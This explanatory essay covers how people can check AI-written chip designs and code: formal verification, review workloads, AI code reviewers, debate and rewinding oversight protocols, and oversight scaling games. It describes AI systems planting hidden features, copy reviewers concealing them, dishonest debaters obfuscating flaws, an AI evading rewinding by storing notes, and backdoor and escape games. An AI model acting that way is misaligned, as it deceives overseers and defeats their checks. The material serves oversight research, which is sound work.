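Chip engineers mostly use proof to show either that two versions of a design behave alike (equivalence checking) or that one design has a stated property (property checking).

For example, suppose a pump's motor should run if a nurse has pressed start and some of the dose is left to deliver, or if a nurse has pressed start and the pump is flushing its tube. An AI system replaces the circuit for this rule with a smaller one, in which the motor runs if a nurse has pressed start and either of the other two conditions holds. The three yes-or-no inputs give eight cases. The last column shows a faulty rewrite, in which the motor runs during flushing whether or not anyone has pressed start.

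| Start pressed | Dose remaining | Flushing | Original | Smaller circuit | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Off | Off | Off |
| No | No | Yes | Off | Off | **Runs** |
| No | Yes | No | Off | Off | Off |
| No | Yes | Yes | Off | Off | **Runs** |
| Yes | No | No | Off | Off | Off |
| Yes | No | Yes | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Yes | Yes | No | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs | Runs | Runs |

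The smaller circuit matches the original in all eight cases, so engineers can use it without asking how the AI system came up with it. With hundreds of inputs, nobody could write out the table. The software instead joins the two circuits and searches for a combination of inputs that makes their outputs differ. It either finds one, which engineers can try, or proves that none exists.

Real chips also have memory, so their behaviour depends on what happened earlier. Equivalence checkers usually pair each memory element in one version with its counterpart in the other, then compare only the logic between these elements, one clock cycle at a time. But a redesign may leave some elements without a counterpart. This could easily happen with a multiplier like OpenAI's, which needs one cycle instead of two. When it does, the software must compare behaviour over several cycles, which is much harder.

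Multiplier circuits are hard to prove correct even within a single clock cycle, and engineers need special methods for them. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the binary decision diagram, a standard way of representing circuits for comparison, grows exponentially with the number of bits in the numbers being multiplied.

### Proving that the motor always stops

As a small example of property checking, suppose the set dose is three units. The chip stores the number of units delivered, from 0 to 3, and whether the motor is on, so it has eight possible states. At each clock tick, a running motor delivers one unit, then keeps running only if the new count is below three. Pressing start has an effect only if the count is below three. The property to prove is that the motor is never on when the count is three.

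The chip begins at 0 with the motor off. Pressing start leads to 0 with the motor on, then 1 on, 2 on, and 3 off. Pressing start again at 3 does nothing. So the chip can reach only five of the eight states, and "3 on" isn't one of them. This holds for any sequence of button presses, however long. If the designer had forgotten to block the start button at 3, the software would have found the forbidden state and listed the presses that lead to it.

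Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. The toy pump has three bits, so it has eight possible states. A design with 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a real chip has far more than 300 bits.

Software can often avoid checking the states one by one. Suppose the pump's counter has 32 bits, which makes about 8.6 billion states with the motor included. The motor is off at the beginning, and at every tick the design lets it run only if the new count is below the set dose. Therefore no tick can lead to a forbidden state, whatever the previous state was. This takes one step of reasoning for a counter of any size.

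This is easy only because a single rule in the design guarantees the property. Usually the property also depends on facts about other parts of the chip, such as that the counter never skips a value, and somebody has to guess those facts and prove them first. AI systems could be very useful for making these guesses, because the software will fail to prove a wrong guess, so the guess does no harm.

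When engineers can't prove that a chip design will never go wrong, they may settle for proving that nothing goes wrong in the first 50 clock cycles, but a chip running at 100 MHz gets through those in half a microsecond. They can also prove properties of each module separately, using assumptions about how the neighbouring modules behave, but then people have to check those assumptions as well.

Proof has replaced much of the testing for at least one commercial processor. Intel made formal verification its main method for checking the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions, and stopped using tests chosen to raise coverage there (Kaivola et al., *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, 2009). The work took about twenty person-years, and it helped that engineers can say exactly what an instruction such as "add" should do.

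### What the proof leaves out

Suppose the toy pump also has a test command, left in by accident, that sets the count back to zero. The motor would run again and the patient would get a second dose. The proof would still be valid, because the motor is never on when the count is three. The engineers meant to specify a property of the patient's treatment, but the property they wrote down was about the counter.

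This is the main reason formal verification can miss hidden features, and it helps explain why the stronger formal technique caught only nine of the 21 planted bugs at Hack@DAC. One answer is to specify everything by writing a simple reference model that gives the correct output in every situation, without worrying about speed or size, and then proving that the chip matches it. The forgotten test command would then show up as a difference. This is fairly practical for processor cores, because the instruction set already describes most of what the core should do. For the pump, the engineers would have to write and check what amounts to a second, much shorter design.

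Even a proof against a complete reference model covers only the behaviour that the model describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of weaknesses in most modern processors. The processors gave correct results, but abandoned calculations left traces in their fast memory, and attackers could use timing to detect these traces and learn secrets such as passwords. A proof that every instruction gave the right answer wouldn't have ruled out these attacks.

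The proof is also about a model of the chip, in which every signal is exactly 0 or 1 and changes on time. Thompson's evolved circuit depended on physical effects that no such model includes. Ordinary chips match the model much more closely because engineers work hard to make them do so, but heat, ageing or a manufacturing fault can still make a chip behave differently.

### Should people demand proofs from AI systems?

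In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people should build powerful AI systems to provably meet human-specified requirements, and that nothing else can guarantee control. No AI system, however intelligent, can construct a valid proof of a false statement. People could therefore let an untrusted system write a program along with a proof that it meets the requirements, and run the program only if a simple checker accepts the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would also build this rule into hardware, with chips that won't run code without the required proof.

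Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to do most of the proving, which had been too laborious for people, and their prediction has held up well. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. With Con-leche, an AI system wrote a useful program and a proof that it works, which is closer still to what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind. If proofs about chips came to need that much less work, Intel's twenty person-years would no longer be much of an obstacle. Checking could become one instead, since de Moura says that the current way of running independent checkers won't cope with the billion-line libraries people are now proposing.

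Andrew Dickson objects to the plan on different grounds. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that people won't get strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world, because a proof is about symbols and can be no better than the model that connects them to the world. To prove that an AI system won't cause a pandemic, people would need a detailed model of human biology and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson doesn't expect advances in AI to provide these any time soon. People also couldn't check such a proof just by downloading a file, because somebody would have to inspect the actual machine to confirm that it matches the proof's assumptions.

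Supporters have responded by proposing more limited guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows how well the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. Nora Ammann, a co-author, replied to Dickson and other critics in 2025 that the approach doesn't need a perfect model of the whole world and that people can apply it to particular uses of AI. Engineers already design bridges this way, using simplified physics and generous safety margins. But they can learn from centuries of bridge collapses, and nobody has a comparable record for very capable AI systems.

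The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle this dispute, because Dickson's main objection was that the safety claims we want to prove have no exact statement. Experts had examined the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before it was proved. Faster proving doesn't give us a similarly exact statement of "This AI system will not harm anyone."

Chips are better suited to proof than most physical things, and the pump's engineers could use it for a large part of their job. Suppose they turn their 1,000 requirements into formal properties of five lines each. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read all 5,000 lines in 25 hours, compared with 500 hours for the code, so all six engineers would have time to read every property. They should write the properties themselves, or at least not leave that to the AI system that designed the chip, as Architect Labs did with Redwood. The inspection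 that Dickson says somebody must do is also partly possible, since researchers can already compare a finished chip with its layout under a microscope.

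## How much can a human team review when AI output keeps growing?

One engineer could read the infusion pump's formal properties in 25 hours, which is manageable for a single chip. But most people who review AI systems' work maintain software that changes every day. They usually have no exact specification for it, so they have to read the new code as it arrives.

Suppose ten engineers work on the same program. Each spends two hours a day on review and reads 300 lines an hour, a bit faster than the pace assumed for the pump's hardware code. Together they can read 6,000 lines a day, and they write 5,000, so they can review everything they write. Then they start using AI systems, and their output rises eightfold to 40,000 lines a day. With the same two hours each, they can read 15 percent of it.

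To read all the code, each of the ten engineers would have to review for more than 13 hours a day, or read a line roughly every two seconds in the time they now spend on review. Hiring an eleventh engineer who also used AI would leave the share of code reviewed at 15 percent, because the new engineer would review 600 lines a day but add another 4,000. To review everything, the team would need about 15 more people who read code for eight hours a day and wrote none.

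### Anthropic's eightfold increase

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer merged, or added to the shared program, eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent in early 2025.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic suspects that even this was too high. But the number of lines is more relevant to reviewers' workload, because reviewers have to read long-winded code too.

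Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. One of its examples suggests that people might avoid this by measuring the results instead of reading every change. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. People can confirm the drop in errors without reading each fix, but they can't tell from it whether any of the fixes broke something else.

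Other companies have published similar figures. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. They could approve code after an hour of careful reading or a quick glance. Every week, engineers at the payments company Stripe merge over 1,300 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) written entirely by AI agents. If each took 20 minutes to review, Stripe would need about 11 full-time reviewers, which a company of its size could easily afford. The strain AI output puts on reviewers therefore depends on how many people a company is willing to assign to review it.

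### Longer changes and fewer comments

Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed comprehension audits, also measured how people review public code. They collected pull requests from 2,135 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared pull requests from October 2025 to June 2026 with those from the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in use.

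Bodkin and colleagues could recognise AI-assisted changes only by traces such as a note naming Claude as co-author. They found traces in 17 percent of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, but many tools leave none, so the true share is probably higher. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

Reviewers' comments didn't keep up. By June 2026 people were leaving 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had left on changes in early 2024. On changes with no trace of AI, the figure was 46 percent. These rates cover only merged changes that at least one person had reviewed, and they leave out the accounts that submit changes in very large numbers. The monthly totals also give the average length of a change and the number of comments on it:

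| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, and most of the drop in comments per line came from changes getting longer. This is only partly reassuring, because reviewers have more to check in a longer change and might be expected to comment more.

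Fewer comments could mean that reviewers were paying less attention, as Bodkin and colleagues suspect, or that the code was cleaner, perhaps because automated reviewers had already caught the small mistakes. The line counts include automatically generated files, which people rarely comment on, and the comment counts leave out anything reviewers wrote in a summary or told the author directly. The drop on changes with no trace of AI could also have several causes. Some of those changes probably did involve AI, and reviewers who are short of time may read everyone's work less carefully.

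To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to check what reviewers miss. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Alan Chan and others for companies to check how much review the code behind known defects had received. Comment counts can't replace this, because a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comments, just like one who doesn't read at all.

The share of changes that people reviewed is an even weaker measure of attention. Bodkin and colleagues counted a change as reviewed if one person other than the author formally reviewed it within eight weeks, however briefly. The ten engineers in the example could review every pull request by this definition and still read only 15 percent of the lines. The lower share for AI-assisted changes may not mean much either, because the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors.

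Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In early 2024, people reviewed about 390 of the 790 changes these accounts merged in an average month. In June 2026, they reviewed 1,539 of 7,781. People reviewed about four times as many changes, but the share they reviewed fell from about half to a fifth. But in the 332 projects that were active in every quarter studied, the share fell only from about 49 to 44 percent, so most of the decline seems to come from newer or less active projects.

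### What 655 firms did with their reviewers

Commercial firms seem to have reacted differently. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The firms in the data adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that hadn't yet adopted them. If output rose by 50 percent at the adopters and 10 percent at the others, for example, they would attribute the difference to AI.

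This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because how long a firm takes to complete security checks and legal approval has little to do with how fast it is growing. But a firm that approves new tools quickly may also be better run in other ways.

The November version of Chen and Stratton's paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers produced 44 percent more lines of code and 35.7 percent more pull requests, but completed only 13.7 percent more of the tasks on their lists, and that increase was barely statistically significant. Changes took 56.1 percent longer to get approved. They waited longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer.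 Reviewers also left 38.6 percent more comments per change. In the August version, which covered 718 firms, Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revisions.

Reviewers at these firms seem to have been reading more thoroughly, while comments on the public projects became sparser. Some of the firms' extra comments may have come from AI review tools, which 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted, although people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. The firms also pay their reviewers and can tell them to spend more time reviewing, which a public project that relies on volunteers can't do.

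Chen and Stratton estimate that the firms' review labour rose by 43.4 percent while their coding labour fell by 22.7 percent. The number of lines of code rose by 44 percent, so review labour per line stayed about the same. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

Woodruff, who writes a newsletter about software, had claimed two days earlier that most teams approve large volumes of code without proper review. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew the claim and concluded that review works as a safeguard under heavy load. In Woodruff's view, firms produced many more pull requests but completed only slightly more tasks because reviewers were catching bad code and sending it back.

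This is probably part of the explanation. But some of the extra code may have been useless but not faulty, so reviewers would have had less to catch than we would assume from the numbers. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay to have their engineering analysed are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts are a poor measure of how often software fails in use.

The bigger difficulty is that 44 percent is a small increase compared with Anthropic's. If the ten engineers' output rose 44 percent, from 5,000 to 7,200 lines a day, and they spent 43.4 percent more time on review, they could read about 8,600 lines a day, enough to cover all of it. If their output rose eightfold, the same extra effort would cover about 22 percent. Chen and Stratton's results are good evidence that firms can absorb a moderate increase by moving people into review, but they don't show that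 this would work for an increase as large as Anthropic's.

Firms may also struggle to add reviewers quickly. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. A new reviewer would need time to learn a program that was changing faster than before.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review speed stays the same, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they are a model's projections, but the difference between them gives firms a strong reason to want faster reviews.

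### Eight times the code and a fifth more releases

A study of more than 100,000 developers, using public GitHub data and Microsoft's internal records, found an even wider gap between writing code and releasing software. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest AI coding tools increased the lines of code written by 741 percent, while software releases rose by 20 percent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, attribute the gap to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all. In economists' standard model, any value below 1 means that a fixed amount of human effort limits total output, however much AI effort a firm adds.

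For an elasticity of 0.25, and assuming for simplicity that the two kinds of effort are equally important, the model is:

output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When human and AI effort are both 1, output is 1. Raising AI effort to 8 increases output by about 26 percent. Any further increase adds almost nothing, because the AI term is already close to zero. But doubling human effort while AI effort stays at 8 raises output to about 2.5 times its original level. In this model, a firm that already has plenty of AI-written code gains far more from adding people than from adding code.

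Demirer and colleagues' measure of human effort includes deciding what to build, testing it and preparing it for release as well as review, so their estimate doesn't show how much of the delay comes from reading code. Counting releases also ignores their size. If each release contained more improvements than before, users gained more than 20 percent. But in four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use, so at least there, the extra code hadn't led people to use more software.

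### What reviewers say about their work

Records of comments and waiting times don't show what reviewing is like for reviewers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads. They also surveyed 2,590 other developers there in July and August. The median survey respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, so the two hours a day in the example are realistic.

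Most of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding said it had become harder to keep up. Some of the comparisons rest on only about 300 answers:

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
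| Authors who couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |

Some things had improved. For example, 47 percent of respondents said they now saw fewer changes whose descriptions lacked necessary context, while 20 percent saw more. Respondents reported no clear change in how often code arrived without evidence of adequate testing, or in how often colleagues merged changes before they could review them.

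These answers are memories and impressions from one company, and only 9 percent of the people emailed responded. Reviewers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the busiest may not have had time. Still, the answers make it less convincing that cleaner code alone explains the drop in comments in Bodkin and colleagues' figures. If it did, reviewers would have little reason to say that their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. One interviewee recalled, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line."

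As the amount of code grows, reviewers are also becoming less able to safely skim the work of colleagues they trust. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because a reviewer can't tell how much attention the author paid to the AI system's work.

Many reviewers cope by choosing what to read. In the survey, 57 percent said they were more selective within a change, and 36 percent judged a change's risk before deciding how much attention to give it. This is sensible if they can recognise a risky change. But an interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem and would also have damaged how people normally view their email. The team noticed only after the change had gone in. A reviewer who had classed it as a small, local fix would have given it little attention.

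Of the measures that didn't depend on AI reviewers, the one respondents most often found helpful was expecting authors to check their own work before submitting it. This shifts reading from reviewers to authors, but the ten engineers would still have 40,000 lines to read between them. Authors can read faster if they know what the code is supposed to do. Newman and colleagues also found teams that refuse changes above a certain size. Smaller changes are easier to follow, but people will submit more of them unless they also write less code.

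### Does anyone need to read every line?

Some people in the industry would say that the 15 percent in the example doesn't matter, because reading lines of code is the wrong way to keep software safe. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps in adopting AI and said Anthropic was on the third and pushing towards the fourth. According to Bodkin and colleagues, people at the third step intervene only in exceptional cases and rely on automatic reviews and limits on what goes into the agents for protection. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who searched Lean's kernel for errors, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

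People on this side of the dispute can point out that developers have relaxed their checks before. Modern code review developed as a lighter alternative to code inspection, in which people with assigned roles examined the code together in formal meetings. Reviewers also miss a lot when they read code, as Braz and colleagues found even among those looking for security problems. A team might protect users better by testing thoroughly, releasing each change to a few people first and withdrawing it if something goes wrong.

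The security organisation OWASP and Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, require a person to review every change, citing security and the need for somebody to be responsible. Bodkin and colleagues point to a 2014 study of three software projects in which greater participation in reviews predicted fewer defects after release. The study predates AI coding agents. It also doesn't prove that reviews prevent defects, because careful teams may both review more and write better code.

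Which side is right depends partly on whether people can undo a mistake. A company that finds a fault in its website can often restore the old version within minutes, so it can accept some failures and learn from them. The pump's manufacturer can't remove a faulty circuit from a chip that is already in a hospital.

Tests are good at showing whether software does what somebody asked for, but a human reviewer can also notice things nobody asked for. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that AI systems tend to add things a program doesn't need. The interviewee often asks code authors whether they meant to include such an addition, and they often say no. Software with these accidental, hidden features could easily pass tests based on its specification.

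Chip engineers stopped reading individual gates because they had a proof that the gates matched the code. Most software teams have no such proof, but they may not need one for the whole program if they can limit where a serious mistake could happen. Suppose the pump's engineers require the AI system to put all the code that controls the motor into 6,000 of the design's 100,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, each of the six could read it all in 30 hours. They would also need a proof that nothing in the other 94,000 lines can start the motor or change the dose, because otherwise a hidden feature there could harm a patient.

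## Can AI reviewers do the checking for people?

The ten engineers who can read only 15 percent of their new code could have AI systems read all of it. A company can run as many AI reviewers as it can pay for, so volume would no longer be the main problem. But people would have to decide how much to trust the reviewers, which also make mistakes and are often copies of the system that wrote the code.

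### What AI code reviewers catch

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The company tried the reviewer on its old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, before they reached users.

All of these bugs had got past the checks Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third of them is an improvement. But the company doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught every bug. The test also used old code, which Anthropic describes as the work of its engineers. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so the reviewer mostly checks Claude's work, and the test doesn't show how well it does that.

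OpenAI also uses an AI model to review every pull request in its internal repositories. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that over 80 percent of developers' reactions to the model's comments are positive. Those reactions are a weak measure of accuracy, because it can be hard to tell whether a comment is right. Trębacz sometimes dismissed a comment and found out only after an hour of investigating that it was correct. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the comments also found it difficult, since they didn't maintain the code.

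OpenAI has to choose how much the reviewer reports. When people tell the model to list every possible problem instead of only serious bugs, it finds more real bugs, but a larger share of its reports are false alarms. Trębacz thinks a comment is worth making if the trouble it could prevent outweighs the time people spend checking it and the harm it would do if it were wrong. This is sensible for everyday software, but it means that code can still have bugs when the reviewer makes no comments. Trębacz has already seen people at OpenAI start to rely on the reviewer, and worries that they will take its approval to mean that code is safe to release.

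*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of those surveyed, 47 percent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, but 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code.

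Seventy-four percent of respondents said a person always or usually checks what the AI reviewer flags. This protects a team from false alarms, but not from the bugs the AI reviewer misses. To learn of those, a team would have to track the defects that reach its users, and only 22 percent said their organisations do.

### Why a copy of the author makes a weaker reviewer

Suppose an AI system leaves 100 faults in a program. Sixty are slips, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus, and 40 come from misunderstanding what the program is for. An independent reviewer who catches 80 percent of the slips and half of the misunderstandings will leave 32 faults. A copy of the system may catch just as many slips but share nearly all of the misunderstandings. If it catches only two of the 40 misunderstandings, it will leave 50 faults.

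Running the copy again may catch more slips, but it won't help much with the misunderstandings. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI model judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. That verdict was still wrong for about 12.3 percent of the sentences, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the runs make.

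The same weakness arises when one AI system designs a chip and writes its tests, but a reviewer that shares the author's aims creates a further problem. If an AI system had a reason to put a hidden feature into the pump's blueprint, a copy might have the same reason not to mention it. Trębacz acknowledges that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are part of the same model, so the writer might produce code that gets past the reviewer by default. OpenAI tries to test for this.

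### How a debate between AI systems works

One response is to reward the reviewer for proving the author wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pull request too complex for a person to review. One AI system, the author, has written the code, and another, the critic, looks for flaws.

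1. The critic says that a particular function gives the wrong result for a particular input.
2. The author goes through the function step by step and argues that the result is right.
3. The critic picks out one step, which uses a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), and says the library doesn't behave as the author claims.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company is running a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

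The two systems now disagree only about which version the company is running. The human judge just has to look that up, and doesn't need to read the pull request.

This narrowing can be very fast. Suppose an AI system reports that the pump's chip delivered the right dose in a simulation of a million steps, and a critic says it didn't. The system states what was in the chip's memory halfway through. If the critic disputes this, they repeat the process on the first half of the simulation. If the critic accepts it, the mistake must be in the second half, so they repeat the process there. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, which one of the six engineers can check by hand.

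Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge who can do only quick calculations can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, as well as questions for which a "no" has no short proof, such as whether a chip has a hidden feature. In a debate, the author can say that there is no such feature, and the critic then has to point to one.

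In theory, debate could let people check far more than they could with certificates alone. But perfect play would require debaters with unlimited computing power. A real critic might fail to find the feature, and the author would win with a false claim.

### When both systems know there is a flaw but can't find it

A dishonest debater can also make a flaw impossible to locate. Suppose it claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when the number is actually the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

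The critic knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If it picks a range at random, nine times out of ten it will challenge a true claim and lose. Even if it picks the right range, the author can divide that range into ten smaller ones and make the same argument again. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

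One solution, from 2024, is to make the author write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer every plausible objection. But for a large pull request, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the critic has to do. They call the author the prover and the critic the estimator. The estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover must then point to an estimate that is too high or too low.

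In the example with the prime number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true and also predict that exactly one is false, which is enough to reject the prover's main claim. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error in the estimate it picks, so to earn much it would have to pick the one false claim, where an estimate of 90 percent is badly wrong. But the prover hasn't located the factor either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it then divides that claim's range into ten, the estimate in the next round will be off by about one point.

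Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this without much more computing power than the prover, as long as each split produces only a few claims. Their upper limit on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim in a split.

The drawback is that some correct arguments also fail. An honest prover is sure to win only if it can determine whether each smaller claim is true and the argument is stable, meaning that slight doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. Suppose 80 out of 120 studies find that a drug works. The claim that most studies support the drug is fairly stable, because at least 20 of the 80 would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right is much less stable. If each step independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of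 them are right is only 37 percent.

The claim that none of the 300 modules in the pump's chip has a hidden feature is more like the chain, since a single bad module makes it false. A prover that argued module by module would therefore have trouble winning even if the claim were true. It would need a different kind of argument, perhaps one with several overlapping tests of each module. This limitation is inconvenient but fairly safe, because the estimator can still beat false arguments when they are unstable.

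The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions. A prover that lied about one blueprint in 200 would still be right 99.5 percent of the time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimator would catch that lie. This matters for hidden features, which are presumably rare. The results are purely theoretical so far. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

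### Questioning an AI system that can't remember the last question

Debate also assumes that one of the two systems will argue for the truth. If both are copies of a model that is hiding something, that assumption may fail. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do without it. The method relies on people controlling the computer that runs the AI system. They can save the system's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because restoring the state erases the first exchange.

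Suppose an AI system reads a company's records and makes 10,000 small judgments, from which it concludes that the company broke no laws. (Guan and colleagues mention a similar case.) A human expert could make each of these judgments. After the system has worked out all of them, people save its state. They ask for one judgment, restore the saved state, ask for another, and compare each answer with an expert's. They also need to know that the 10,000 judgments lead to the conclusion, which a computer can confirm with a few more questions of the same kind.

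The expert can check just a small sample of the judgments if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share of them changed. Suppose there are 10,000 judgments, and the conclusion would change only if more than 5 percent of them did. If the conclusion is wrong, more than 500 judgments must be wrong, and a random sample of 60 has at least a 95 percent chance of including one of those.

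Guan and colleagues tried the method on calculations that used a simple program for recognising handwritten digits, which stood in for the expert. The largest calculation used the program about 67 million times. The checker used it only about 76 times and took an eighth of the time needed to repeat the calculation. For calculations that used the program fewer than about seven million times, repeating the calculation was quicker than checking it. The checker also has to go through a description of the whole calculation once beforehand, though it can reuse the result for later inputs.

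The method fails if the AI system can store notes somewhere that people don't restore to its earlier state. A coding agent could do this by writing files or sending messages, so people would have to run it on a closed machine and restore everything at once.

The method also wouldn't help much to find hidden features. If only one of the pump's 300 modules contains a hidden feature, a random sample of the system's judgments about the modules will probably miss it, just as a random sample of the modules themselves would.

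### Four games between stronger and weaker models

These theorems describe what should happen under ideal conditions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how oversight works when the system under review is more capable than its overseer. In the study, AI models of different strengths played four games against each other. In each game, one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this.

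They gave every model two ratings for each game, one as attacker and one as overseer, using the Elo system from chess:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half of its games if the ratings are equal and about 9 percent if it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. A 400-point gap in general rating means people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of 11. The table gives the estimated success rates for an overseer rated 400 points below the attacker.

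| Game | What happens | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to work out which of the six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model judges | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A model adds hidden behaviour to a short program, and another inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor | 9.4% |

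A judge who tossed a coin would be right in 50 percent of debates, so debate's much higher success rate is less impressive than it looks. As the gap widens, success rates generally fall further, and debate's settles at about 50 percent.

These estimates already assume people arrange the oversight in the best way the researchers could calculate. For example, people could use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee an even stronger one. Each step is easier this way, but all the steps have to succeed.

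The games differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate, better judges were right more often, while better debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, but only because stronger attackers were more likely to write a program that met the rules of the game. The overseers caught their working entries about as often as those of weaker attackers, so the result isn't strong evidence that AI reviewers will fall behind AI programmers.

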